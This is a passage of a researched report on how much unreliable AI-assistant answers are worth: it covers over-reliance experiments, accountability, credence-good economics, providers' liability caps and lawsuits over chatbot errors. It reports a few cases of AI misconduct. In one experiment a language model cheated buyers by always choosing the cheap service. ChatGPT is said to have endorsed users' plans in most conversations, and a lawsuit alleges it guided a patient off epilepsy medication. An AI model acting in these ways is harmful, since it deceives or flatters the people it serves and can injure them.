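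Mean bids were $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more, since a tool that fails at simple things seems harder to predict. Those failures did lower people's stated expectations of AI more. In an exploratory analysis, participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five failures on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones, but participants who did so more often did not.

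Both patterns in the experiment were easy to learn because the failures were always linked to the size of the diagram. The paper suggests that people may not mind a tool's strange weaknesses as long as they can see where they are. It also proposes a follow-up in which the failures follow no visible pattern. That would be closer to the errors chatbot users meet, which seldom come with a warning.

### When the user supplies part of the answer

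In the model, p is the chance that the user ends up with the right answer. Tests of an assistant on its own do not measure p, because in real use the user has to describe the problem and interpret the reply.

Much of the research on medical advice concerns self-triage, which means deciding whether to go to an emergency room, see a doctor or stay at home. According to the review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, language models working alone chose the right level of care in 58% to 70% of cases, averaged within each study, while lay people working alone did so in 47% to 62%. The models in these studies are now old, but the figures suggest that people would have gained a little, on average, by following the model's advice.

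Experiments in which people use AI to answer medical questions have been less encouraging. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a registry entry for a trial by Lahore University of Management Sciences, cites findings that lay people with a standard chatbot did worse than people using conventional methods such as a web search. It attributes this to users leaving out symptoms and misreading the advice they got. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which people with access to AI checked fewer facts and did worse when answering medical questions.

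Newer assistants may do better, because a model that prompts users with good questions could make up for some of what they leave out. Two trials are relevant. The Lahore trial, which was recruiting in 2026, compares a standard chat interface with a structured one. The other ran in China from April to July 2025, with a target of 6,360 participants. According to Syfrah (2025), each participant read one of 48 short case descriptions, guessed what was wrong and how urgent it was, and then guessed again after using either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models. The researchers also gave the cases to four models working alone and to 33 physicians. This design can separate how well models do alone from how much they help users, and it includes a comparison with search engines, which most people already have. The registry entry, last updated in November 2025, gives no results.

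The gap between model and user should be smaller for simpler questions. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg has little to leave out or misread. For questions about symptoms, family disputes or taxes, a high score for the assistant alone may greatly overstate p for the user.

### Errors that users do not notice

The argument that unreliable answers have little value seems sound for some tasks, at least those where errors have serious consequences and answers are hard to check. But it doesn't necessarily follow that people will pay little for chatbots or seldom use them. Those decisions depend on the benefit people perceive, and errors they never notice don't reduce it.

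In the tax example, suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time but the user believes it is right 99% of the time, so they see no point in checking. They expect to gain an average of $14.30 per question but lose $6.50. They might lower their estimate of its accuracy after a penalty notice, but the notice may arrive a year later, when they have forgotten where the advice came from. If the assistant overlooked a deduction, they will never learn of the mistake. This user will report that the assistant is very helpful and might pay for a subscription.

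*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as relying on language models "beyond their warranted capabilities". Researchers have found a good deal of it in experiments.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no chatbot, those who had one were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Consulting it also made people more confident, even after it had misled them. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that the 359 participants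 in one experiment followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

Money and feedback only partly helped people reject faulty advice. In the third experiment, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% among the others, but users at home seldom get such quick feedback.

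The chatbot can still be useful despite these results. If the gains and losses from the first experiment held at any mix of right and wrong advice, consulting the chatbot would raise a person's accuracy whenever the chatbot was right more than 37.5% of the time. At 95%, it would raise accuracy by 23 points. Over-reliance does serious damage when a wrong answer does much more harm than a right one does good, as with the tax question but not the recipe. The experiment also probably overstates the everyday danger in one respect, because it used the kind of puzzles that people get wrong on their own.

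People may even question a wrong answer less than a right one. In an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered 67% of questions correctly when the assistant was right and 25% when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they were slightly more confident, spent about eight seconds less on each question, and asked follow-up questions less often (29% of the time, compared with 34%). The paper suggests that people's own intuitions about those questions may have been mistaken, which would have made the assistant's errors sound right to them.

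Records of ordinary conversations are consistent with this, though they are harder to interpret. In the exchanges that Biswas and Lin studied, users asked for support for an answer or disputed it 28.7% of the time, and otherwise carried on. Some of those who carried on may have checked the answer elsewhere, which the records can't show, and others had no reason to. Some of the conversations were also ones that people chose to share publicly, and these may not be typical.

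A person who does nothing with an answer has no need to check it, so failing to check doesn't always mean relying too much. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey of 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Only 19% of those 63 cross-checked what they read, and only 48% followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines or health websites. With 63 people these percentages are rough, but they suggest that some users read a chatbot's medical advice without intending to act on it. For them, both b and L are small.

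Other people suspect that an answer is wrong but use it anyway. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 77 people did a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan with an assistant whose answers contained planted falsehoods. Those who relied on it too much tended to read the task carelessly and copy whole paragraphs. Some hesitated over a falsehood and then accepted it. Doubt is useful only if it leads the user to check the answer, which still costs k.

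Over-reliance therefore weakens the critics' prediction about adoption, even if they are right about errors. Unreliable answers can reduce what an assistant is actually worth to someone without much changing how they use it or what they would pay for it.

### People who trust too little

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, would support the critics' prediction. People who show it abandon a computer's advice after seeing it make even small mistakes, but forgive a person for similar ones. Anthis and colleagues trace the term to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. If users treated assistants this way, a few visible mistakes could drive them away from a product still well worth using.

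In the tax example, suppose the assistant is now right 99% of the time, but an early mistake has convinced the user that the figure is 95%. They look up every rule, so each answer is worth $4.30 to them instead of $14.30, a loss of $10 per question. The over-trusting user also loses $10, by getting −$6.50 where a check would have given them $3.50. The losses are equal only by coincidence, but they show that needless checking can waste as much as blind trust. The two mistakes have opposite effects on demand, however. The distrustful user undervalues the assistant and may stop using it.

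Later work found the opposite of algorithm aversion, called algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer a computer's advice to a person's. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a review that tried to reconcile the two. The review covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan, and found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. If either condition fails, they prefer the human. If this is right, people should be happy to ask an assistant to convert a currency but reluctant to take its advice on a divorce, whatever its error rate on each task.

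In a second review, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found that consumers were, on average, slightly averse to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this aversion depends heavily on context, is changing fast, and often comes from how researchers study it. Many experiments in such reviews predate chatbots and gave people a single recommendation from a system they could not question.

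The bids for the diagram tool don't look like strong aversion either. Participants bid less than the tool's record seemed to justify, but this gap was largest when the tool had failed least, and further failures lowered their bids only slightly. People strongly averse to imperfect machines should have done the opposite. In practice, errors haven't driven most people away from chatbots. Most respondents in the survey mentioned earlier had recently noticed a chatbot getting something wrong and were still using one.

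That survey could not include anyone who had tried an assistant, seen it make an obvious mistake and stopped using it. People who keep using assistants are likely to be more trusting, or to have tasks where errors do little harm, so studies of current users will tend to overestimate reliance and underestimate aversion.

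## What is lost when no one answers for an error

Suppose an accountant and an AI assistant give the same wrong answer about a tax deduction. The accountant's client can ask how it happened, complain, warn friends, move to another firm and perhaps recover the penalty, while the assistant's user has fewer options. Critics who stress step 2 of the argument, that no one bears consequences for the errors, think an assistant's answers are therefore worth less than an accountant's, even if they are right just as often.

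### What an accountable adviser provides

Accountability means that someone has to explain an error and either face a sanction or compensate for the loss. A human adviser may therefore have to explain their advice on request and, if it is bad, compensate the client and face damage to their reputation or sanctions such as dismissal or the loss of a licence.

Assistants readily give reasons for their recommendations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a charitable donation with either ChatGPT or another person. The odds of giving reasons for a recommendation were about ten times as high for ChatGPT as for a human adviser. But giving reasons for a recommendation is different from explaining how a mistake happened. If a user asks why a tax answer was wrong, the assistant will generate a plausible reply that may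 not describe what happened. The company that made the assistant can seldom explain the mistake either. According to Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, a company can check whether its software works properly but can't see why it produced a particular sentence.

An assistant has no career or licence to lose, so only its maker can lose reputation or be sanctioned for an error. Any compensation would also have to come from the maker, which may or may not owe it depending on its terms of service and the law.

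Löhr thinks a company answers for its chatbot as a product but not for most of what the chatbot says. It would owe customers an apology for racist remarks and a refund for a defective device. But he sees no point in blaming the company if the chatbot says the sun is shining when it isn't, because the device keeps learning from its owner and nobody at the company controls or foresees what it will say. That reason is weaker for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, whose makers train the underlying models themselves. A company can also promise to pay for events it doesn't control, as insurers do for burst pipes, so makers could compensate users for individual wrong answers if they chose to.

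### Whether an assistant can assert anything

Some philosophers go further and argue that an assistant's answer isn't a claim at all, because the assistant can't take responsibility for it (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025, *AI assertion*).

1. To assert something is to take part in a social practice with norms, and to take responsibility for what one says.
2. A speaker can take part only if the people it talks to can sanction it for breaking those norms.
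3. Sanctions require that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker.
4. Nothing is good or bad for current chatbots, because they have no interests of their own.
5. So listeners can't sanction chatbots, and chatbots don't assert anything.

Users keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human feedback may make a model sensitive to their judgments. To show that this isn't enough for a chatbot to count as making assertions, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting inaccurate readings. After a certain number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It seems odd to say that it asserts the temperature, or that pressing the button punishes it.

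One reply is that the company makes assertions through its chatbot. Philosopher Philip Nickel compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and remains responsible for what she says in the shop. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, doubt that the comparison fits, because no one at the company wrote or approved the chatbot's sentences. The comparison works better for a police department that endorses in advance whatever fines its automated system issues.

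Williams and Bayne reply that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers a question about her day with "zoo!" may only partly understand what she is saying, and losing credibility does her no real harm, but she is on her way to making claims as adults do. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and think chatbots do something similar, since chatbots, unlike the thermometer, can defend a claim, give reasons for it and withdraw it when it turns out to be unsupported. On their view, a chatbot's answer is less than a full assertion because the chatbot doesn't face full sanctions, but it is still more than a thermometer reading.

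Neither view settles what an answer is worth. A thermometer asserts nothing, but parents rely on it to decide whether a child has a fever because thermometers have a good record. A good record can substitute for a speaker's responsibility, but less well for an assistant, whose errors are hard to predict from one question to the next. Users therefore have most reason to want someone answerable on questions where they can't judge the assistant's record.

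### Why buyers may discount what they cannot judge

The economic argument doesn't depend on what counts as an assertion. Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. Buyers can inspect search goods, such as clothes, before buying them, and can judge experience goods, such as wine, by consuming them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality can be hard to judge even after purchase. Car repairs are a standard example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

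An assistant's answers can belong to any of these categories. Users can judge a politer letter by reading it and a recipe by cooking it, but they may never learn whether they could have claimed a tax deduction. For answers of that last kind, the argument is:

1. Users can't tell good answers from bad ones, even afterwards.
2. So a careless maker can advertise the same accuracy as a careful one.
3. Warranties, liability and reputation make claims of accuracy believable, because they make false claims expensive.
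4. Makers of assistants offer too little of these.
5. So users discount every maker's claims, and pay less for a good assistant than they would if they could recognise it.

A warranty makes a maker's claim of accuracy believable when offering the warranty would cost a less accurate maker more. Suppose a wrong tax answer costs the user $500 and the maker promises to cover the full loss. That promise costs a maker with 99% accuracy an average of $5 per question, and a maker with 95% accuracy $25. If users pay $10 per question for the warranty, only the more accurate maker can afford to offer it, so the offer is evidence of accuracy.

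However, users can claim only for errors they notice. If they notice one in five, the two makers' average costs fall to $1 and $5, and both can profitably sell the warranty for $10. Warranties are therefore least informative for the answers that are hardest to judge.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested several remedies in an experiment with 936 participants. Sellers knew whether a buyer needed an expensive service or a cheap one, and could cheat. In some versions, a liability rule forced them to provide a service that solved the buyer's problem. The researchers also varied whether buyers could see which service they had received, recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and choose between sellers.

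Liability made the market much more efficient. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't improve efficiency, because sellers often provided too little. Letting sellers build a reputation had little effect. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with Huck, Lünser and Tyran's finding that reputation helped in a game modelled on experience goods. If these results carry over to assistants, the fear of losing customers should improve recipes more than tax answers.

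The final step of the argument assumes that users know they can't judge the answers. People who overestimate an assistant's accuracy won't be less willing to pay for it. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) points to a different harm. It compares AI legal advice to the used-car market described by the economist George Akerlof, in which sellers have little reason to offer good cars because buyers can't recognise them. In the same way, companies that can't prove their assistants are accurate have less reason to improve them, so the result may be worse answers rather than lower prices.

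### How compensation insures users and motivates makers

Compensation protects users against losses and may also make the adviser more careful, but these benefits can differ greatly in value. If 5% of answers are wrong and each error costs $500, a user with no compensation expects to lose $25 per question. If the maker pays back 80% of each loss, an error costs the user $100, and the expected loss falls to $5. That protection alone is worth at most $20 per question to someone who cares only about average losses. Someone who would struggle to find $500 might pay more.

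The maker would have to charge at least $20 per question to cover the average payout, plus the work of handling claims. So a user who cares only about averages gains nothing from the insurance. It is worth only $10 to a user who would otherwise have spent $15 worth of time looking up the rule, because that user can now skip the check and accept an expected loss of $5.

Now suppose that having to pay compensation leads the maker to cut its error rate from 5% to 2%.

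| Average loss per question | Borne by the user | Borne by the maker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation, 5% errors | $25 | $0 | $25 |
| 80% compensation, 5% errors | $5 | $20 | $25 |
| 80% compensation, 2% errors | $2 | $8 | $10 |

Insurance only moves the loss from the user to the maker, but fewer errors reduce the total loss by $15 per question. The maker saves $12 of this in payouts, so the improvement pays for itself if it costs less than $12 per question. Without compensation, the maker would profit from greater accuracy only if it attracted customers or allowed a higher price, both of which are difficult when users can't see that the assistant is more accurate.

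Amir and colleagues propose liability insurance for AI legal services that would serve both purposes. Insurers would compensate users through a simple, fixed procedure and charge companies higher premiums if their systems made more mistakes. They doubt that lawsuits could achieve the same, partly because people who use AI because they can't afford a lawyer can't easily sue over bad advice either. A start-up might also owe far more in damages than it could pay if a single flaw misled many of its thousands of users, and it has no reason to worry about damages beyond what it could pay. This problem is less serious for a company as rich as Google.

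### Search engines, encyclopedias and friends

An answer can be valuable even if no one compensates the user when it is wrong, and people rely on many sources that seldom do. Search engines don't refund the cost of a wasted trip, encyclopedias don't pay for wrong dates, and a friend who recommends a bad plumber owes an apology at most.

People have other reasons to trust these sources. A search engine shows where each page comes from, and the reader may recognise a publisher with a reputation to protect. An encyclopedia often cites sources that the reader can check. A friend can explain their advice, and would be embarrassed to keep giving bad advice. An assistant can gain some of this accountability by linking its claims to known sources, but such links were rare in the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied.

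Even advice that nobody is accountable for can be better than none. Amir and colleagues imagine a traveller, Joe, whose airline won't refund a $50 ticket. A lawyer would charge $500, so Joe would probably drop the claim or settle for very little. An AI adviser that costs $10 makes the claim worth pursuing, even if its advice is sometimes bad, as long as the worst outcome is that he loses the case. But if a court might penalise him for citing cases the AI invented, he could lose more than he stands to gain, and he may not know about that risk.

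Makers of assistants already face one kind of sanction, because subscribers can cancel and free users can switch to a competitor. This threat is weak where individual users can't detect errors, but they may do better by pooling what they know. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* cites a field experiment on expert services by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, in which online ratings improved outcomes for consumers but the chance to diagnose their own problem did not. Published audits like those by Which? could similarly help users of assistants, if people read them and the audits test the kinds of questions people ask.

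### Experiments on responsibility and trust

Most patients surveyed about medical AI want a human to remain responsible. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey in which 596 people in Singapore repeatedly chose between three imaginary hospital AI systems that differed in six respects. Responsibility weighed most in their choices (31.5%), ahead of how well someone could explain the system's suggestions (27.7%) and far ahead of the quality of those suggestions (about 9%). According to Toh and colleagues, an earlier Danish survey, *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021), also found that the doctor's final responsibility mattered most.

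Quality may have mattered little to respondents because every system on offer was at least as good as a doctor, so nobody had to accept worse advice to keep a doctor responsible. The alternative to a responsible doctor was also a responsible "AI system", and respondents could not choose to hold its maker responsible. They may have cared more about having a doctor review the decision than about having someone to blame. In another survey, *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 76% of patients would hold the hospital accountable for a misdiagnosis, 70% the radiologist and 55% the program's developer.

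The adviser's responsibility made less difference when people judged someone who had followed advice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one. The scores were 37.8 and 35.7 out of 100 when the advice was selfish, and 37.5 and 35.0 when it was generous. But participants didn't punish selfish people any less for having followed a human's advice.

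A human's reputation seems to suffer more than an AI's when the two work together. In the simulated academic advising sessions of *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants trusted the human adviser less after errors, even when an AI visibly corrected them. The AI didn't gain trust by correcting them. This supports the idea that a human adviser has more to lose, but it doesn't show that people prefer advice from someone with more to lose.

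In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, neither ChatGPT nor the human advisers were accountable. Some of the 572 participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and others advised them. The deciders rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy than the human advisers by 0.92 standard deviations, a large difference. However, average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

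The human advisers were anonymous strangers who wrote 65 words on average, while ChatGPT wrote 525. ChatGPT also endorsed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and people may trust an adviser who agrees with them. So the experiment suggests that people don't trust advice more just because a human gives it. It didn't test how ChatGPT would compare with an accountant who could lose a client.

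None of these studies measured what people would pay for advice. The closest evidence comes from *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, in which consumers could buy a service from a human or a language model, or leave the market with 1.6 points. Consumers whose problem was solved received 10 points minus the price. Sellers could provide a cheap service that would fail half the time, unless a liability rule required them to solve the problem.

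| Share of consumers who approached a seller | No rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human seller | 66% | 78% |
| Language model | 44–50% | 77–78% |

Consumers avoided the language model more than the human when nothing protected them, and the liability rule removed the difference. Lower prices don't explain this. The model charged its higher price whichever service it provided, and that price fell under the liability rule in only one of the experiment's three versions. In the version where the model had only the instructions, it rose from 5 points to 8. Without the rule, consumers who paid 5 points would have gained 5 half the time and lost 5 half the time, for an average of zero. With the rule, they paid 8 points for a guaranteed solution and were sure to gain 2, which was better than leaving.

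The consumers had to pass a test on the rules before they could take part, whereas many users of assistants probably don't know what protection they have. The sellers also knew the right solution and could withhold it. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had instructions to consider only the seller's earnings, and without a liability rule it always chose the cheap service. Liability can stop that kind of cheating. It can also make an assistant's maker pay for a wrong tax answer, but it can't guarantee a right one if the assistant lacks the correct tax rule.

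## Who bears the loss under contracts and the law

No law requires the maker of an assistant to solve the user's problem, unlike the liability rule in that experiment. Someone who loses money because of a wrong answer has to seek compensation under their contract with the company or under the general law on negligence and defective products.

### What users agree to

All three companies warn in their terms that answers can be wrong, and leave users to check them. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK, users must evaluate an answer for accuracy before using or sharing it, and should not treat it as a substitute for professional advice. Under the US version of Google's *Terms of Service* (2026), users should not rely on Google's services for medical, legal or financial advice unless the terms of a particular service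 permit it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are the strictest, since users should not rely on any answer without independently confirming it.

Few people could follow Anthropic's rule and still get much out of Claude, because they would have to check every answer, even suggestions for dinner. The clause makes more sense as a way to settle in advance who is to blame if an answer is wrong.

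The companies also provide their assistants "as is", meaning they don't promise accuracy, and they cap what a user can claim. The cap is the larger of a fixed sum and the user's recent payments: $100 or 12 months' fees at OpenAI, $200 or 12 months' fees at Google, and $100 or six months' fees at Anthropic. The table shows the caps at late-2026 list prices for someone who has subscribed for the full six or 12 months.

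| Most a US user could claim | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free version | $100 | $200 | $100 |
| Cheap plan | $100 | $200 | none |
| Plan near $20 | $240 | $240 | $120 |
| Most expensive plan | $6,000 | $2,400 | $1,200 |

A subscriber to ChatGPT's cheap plan can claim no more than a free user, because twelve payments of $8 come to only $96.

These sums are the most a user could recover, and most users with a complaint would get nothing. They would first have to show that the company had broken a duty, and the terms give the company few duties. OpenAI and Google exclude indirect and consequential losses, which might include a penalty that someone incurs by acting on a wrong answer. Anthropic excludes direct losses too, as far as the law allows. It also requires users to cover its losses and legal fees if their use of Claude leads to a claim against it, while OpenAI and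 Google require this only of businesses.

The subscription fee is also hard to recover. In *How do I request a refund for my ChatGPT subscription?*, OpenAI describes payments as generally non-refundable. The exceptions it lists include billing errors, unauthorised charges and service failures, but not wrong answers.

Paying more therefore raises the cap but doesn't buy a promise of accuracy. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the company covers ChatGPT Enterprise customers, which are large businesses, against claims that an answer infringed somebody's copyright or other intellectual property. It doesn't cover factual errors, even for hospitals, which have to verify ChatGPT for Healthcare's output.

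The law limits what a disclaimer can exclude. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that some states and countries restrict such clauses, and Google does not limit its liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Consumer law's effect is clearest in OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, where the $100 cap applies only to business use. OpenAI promises European consumers reasonable skill and care, and lets them sue in their local courts under local law. It accepts responsibility for losses that result from its breach of the terms or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user accepted the terms.

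European users must still evaluate answers for themselves. A user could argue that OpenAI's warning about wrong answers shows it foresaw them, and OpenAI could reply that someone who had read the warning should have checked.

Most American users of ChatGPT also agree not to join class actions, the usual way of pursuing small losses. They agree to take disputes to private arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account, though they can still go to a small claims court on their own. If a faulty answer cost each of 100,000 people $40, the total loss would be $4 million, but hardly anyone would go to court for $40.

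### A company bound by its own chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer won a small claims case over a chatbot's wrong answer at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On the day his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within days, but got no refund from the airline.

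To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was inaccurate, that the airline was negligent in making it, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

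The airline might have done better with a contractual defence. It said its conditions of carriage excluded liability but never gave the tribunal the relevant part, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a disclaimer would have worked.

A similar case against the maker of a general assistant would be much harder to win. Air Canada sets its own fares and could easily have made sure its chatbot described them correctly. ChatGPT answers questions about nearly everything, including tax deadlines and airline policies that OpenAI does not set. Its users have also agreed not to rely on it as their only source, which makes it harder to argue that relying on it was reasonable. The decision mainly helps people who ask a shop or bank about its own products through its own chatbot.

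### False statements about people

Unlike users, people whom a chatbot falsely accuses of something may never have accepted its terms. *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025, seems to have been the first lawsuit over such an accusation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about gun rights. The summary falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that this was made up.

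The court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds, which Goldman quotes at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen repeated warnings that it did, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data.

The court also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to hallucinate was itself negligent. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors were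 evidence against this. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

Goldman thinks the claim was so weak that other courts can learn little from it. But he points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits like this one are pointless. He also notes that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard a court would use to judge whether it took enough care.

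The reasoning about disclaimers depended heavily on Riehl being a careful journalist. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will keep giving warnings so much weight as people come to trust AI more and check it less. Judging by Shaw and Nave's experiments, many users are probably already less sceptical than Riehl. A court that asked what ordinary users believe might reach a different result.

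Later claimants have got further, though mostly on preliminary questions. In July 2026 Delaware judge Meghan Adams let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a claim that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, had falsely linked him to sexual assault (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). She thought the case might eventually raise new issues about AI, but decided this stage on ordinary defamation precedents. Her ruling does not establish that the statements were defamatory or that Google must pay.

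James Keene, a former FBI operative by his own account, is suing Google, alleging that its AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murder. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case go ahead in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene now alleges that the false statements continued until late that month, long after he told Google about them. If he proves this, Google will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care, because it would have known about this specific error and not just that AI Overviews tend to make errors.

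A German court held Google liable for AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams, according to Jacqueline So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026). Google is challenging the decision, as MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports. Companies may be easier to hold liable for search summaries than for a chatbot's answers, since the summaries appear to people who never asked for AI and may not have read any warnings.

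None of these claimants is a user who lost money by believing an answer. Their lawsuits could still help users indirectly by leading companies to reduce false statements in general.

### Deaths and psychological harm

The most serious claims against OpenAI concern deaths and mental health. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new lawsuits against the company in San Francisco on October 16. The suits allege negligence, and one concerns the death of a 15-year-old. In another case, covered in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

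These suits don't necessarily depend on a wrong answer, because a chatbot could encourage dependence or fail to direct someone to help without getting a fact wrong. So even if the families win, the rulings might do little for someone who got bad tax advice.

A lawsuit over an epilepsy drug comes closer to the errors that ordinary users worry about. Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT helped their daughter reduce her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure medicine, from 400 milligrams to zero before she died in 2026. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death. The parents sued in California in October, relying partly on product liability. They also argue that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing the schedule for reducing the dose,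 according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

OpenAI's service terms state that its products are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. That disclaimer may not protect the company if ChatGPT gave a patient a detailed treatment schedule anyway. Disclaimers also tend to offer less protection when someone is hurt. In Britain, for example, a business cannot use its terms to exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence. But a family suing over a death would still have to prove that the advice caused it, which is often hard when the person was already ill.

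*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14. The states filed separately but share lawyers, and many of their accusations resemble those that Meta settled in August. After these lawsuits, it is no longer plausible that OpenAI can ignore the harm its assistant does, but they are too recent to show what it will have to pay. A state can also win penalties or changes to a product without any user receiving money.

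### Two new statutes

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will make some of these claims easier. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. Software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, counts as a product. A company can't exclude this liability in its terms. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but a court can presume either point if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

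The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The old 1985 rules still cover harm from earlier versions of an assistant. Since companies update their assistants all the time, courts may have to decide how big a change makes an assistant a new product.

It is less clear whether a wrong answer makes an assistant defective. The directive does not treat information as a product, so a mistake in the text of an e-book is not covered. A company could argue that an assistant's answer is also information. A claimant could reply that the defect is in the software, which should have produced a safe answer.

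This dispute doesn't affect someone who has only lost money, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, although national law may provide other remedies. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A patient hospitalised after taking a dose that an assistant recommended might therefore have a claim under the directive, but a taxpayer who received a penalty would not.

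Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, people or companies that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's similar argument about its chatbot would presumably have failed in California as well. But the law doesn't create a new right to compensation, and defendants can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

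### A wrong answer about a tax deadline

Suppose an assistant gives someone the wrong tax filing deadline, and they file late and owe a $500 penalty. The tax authority will collect it from the taxpayer regardless of who gave the advice, so the question is whether the taxpayer can get the money back.

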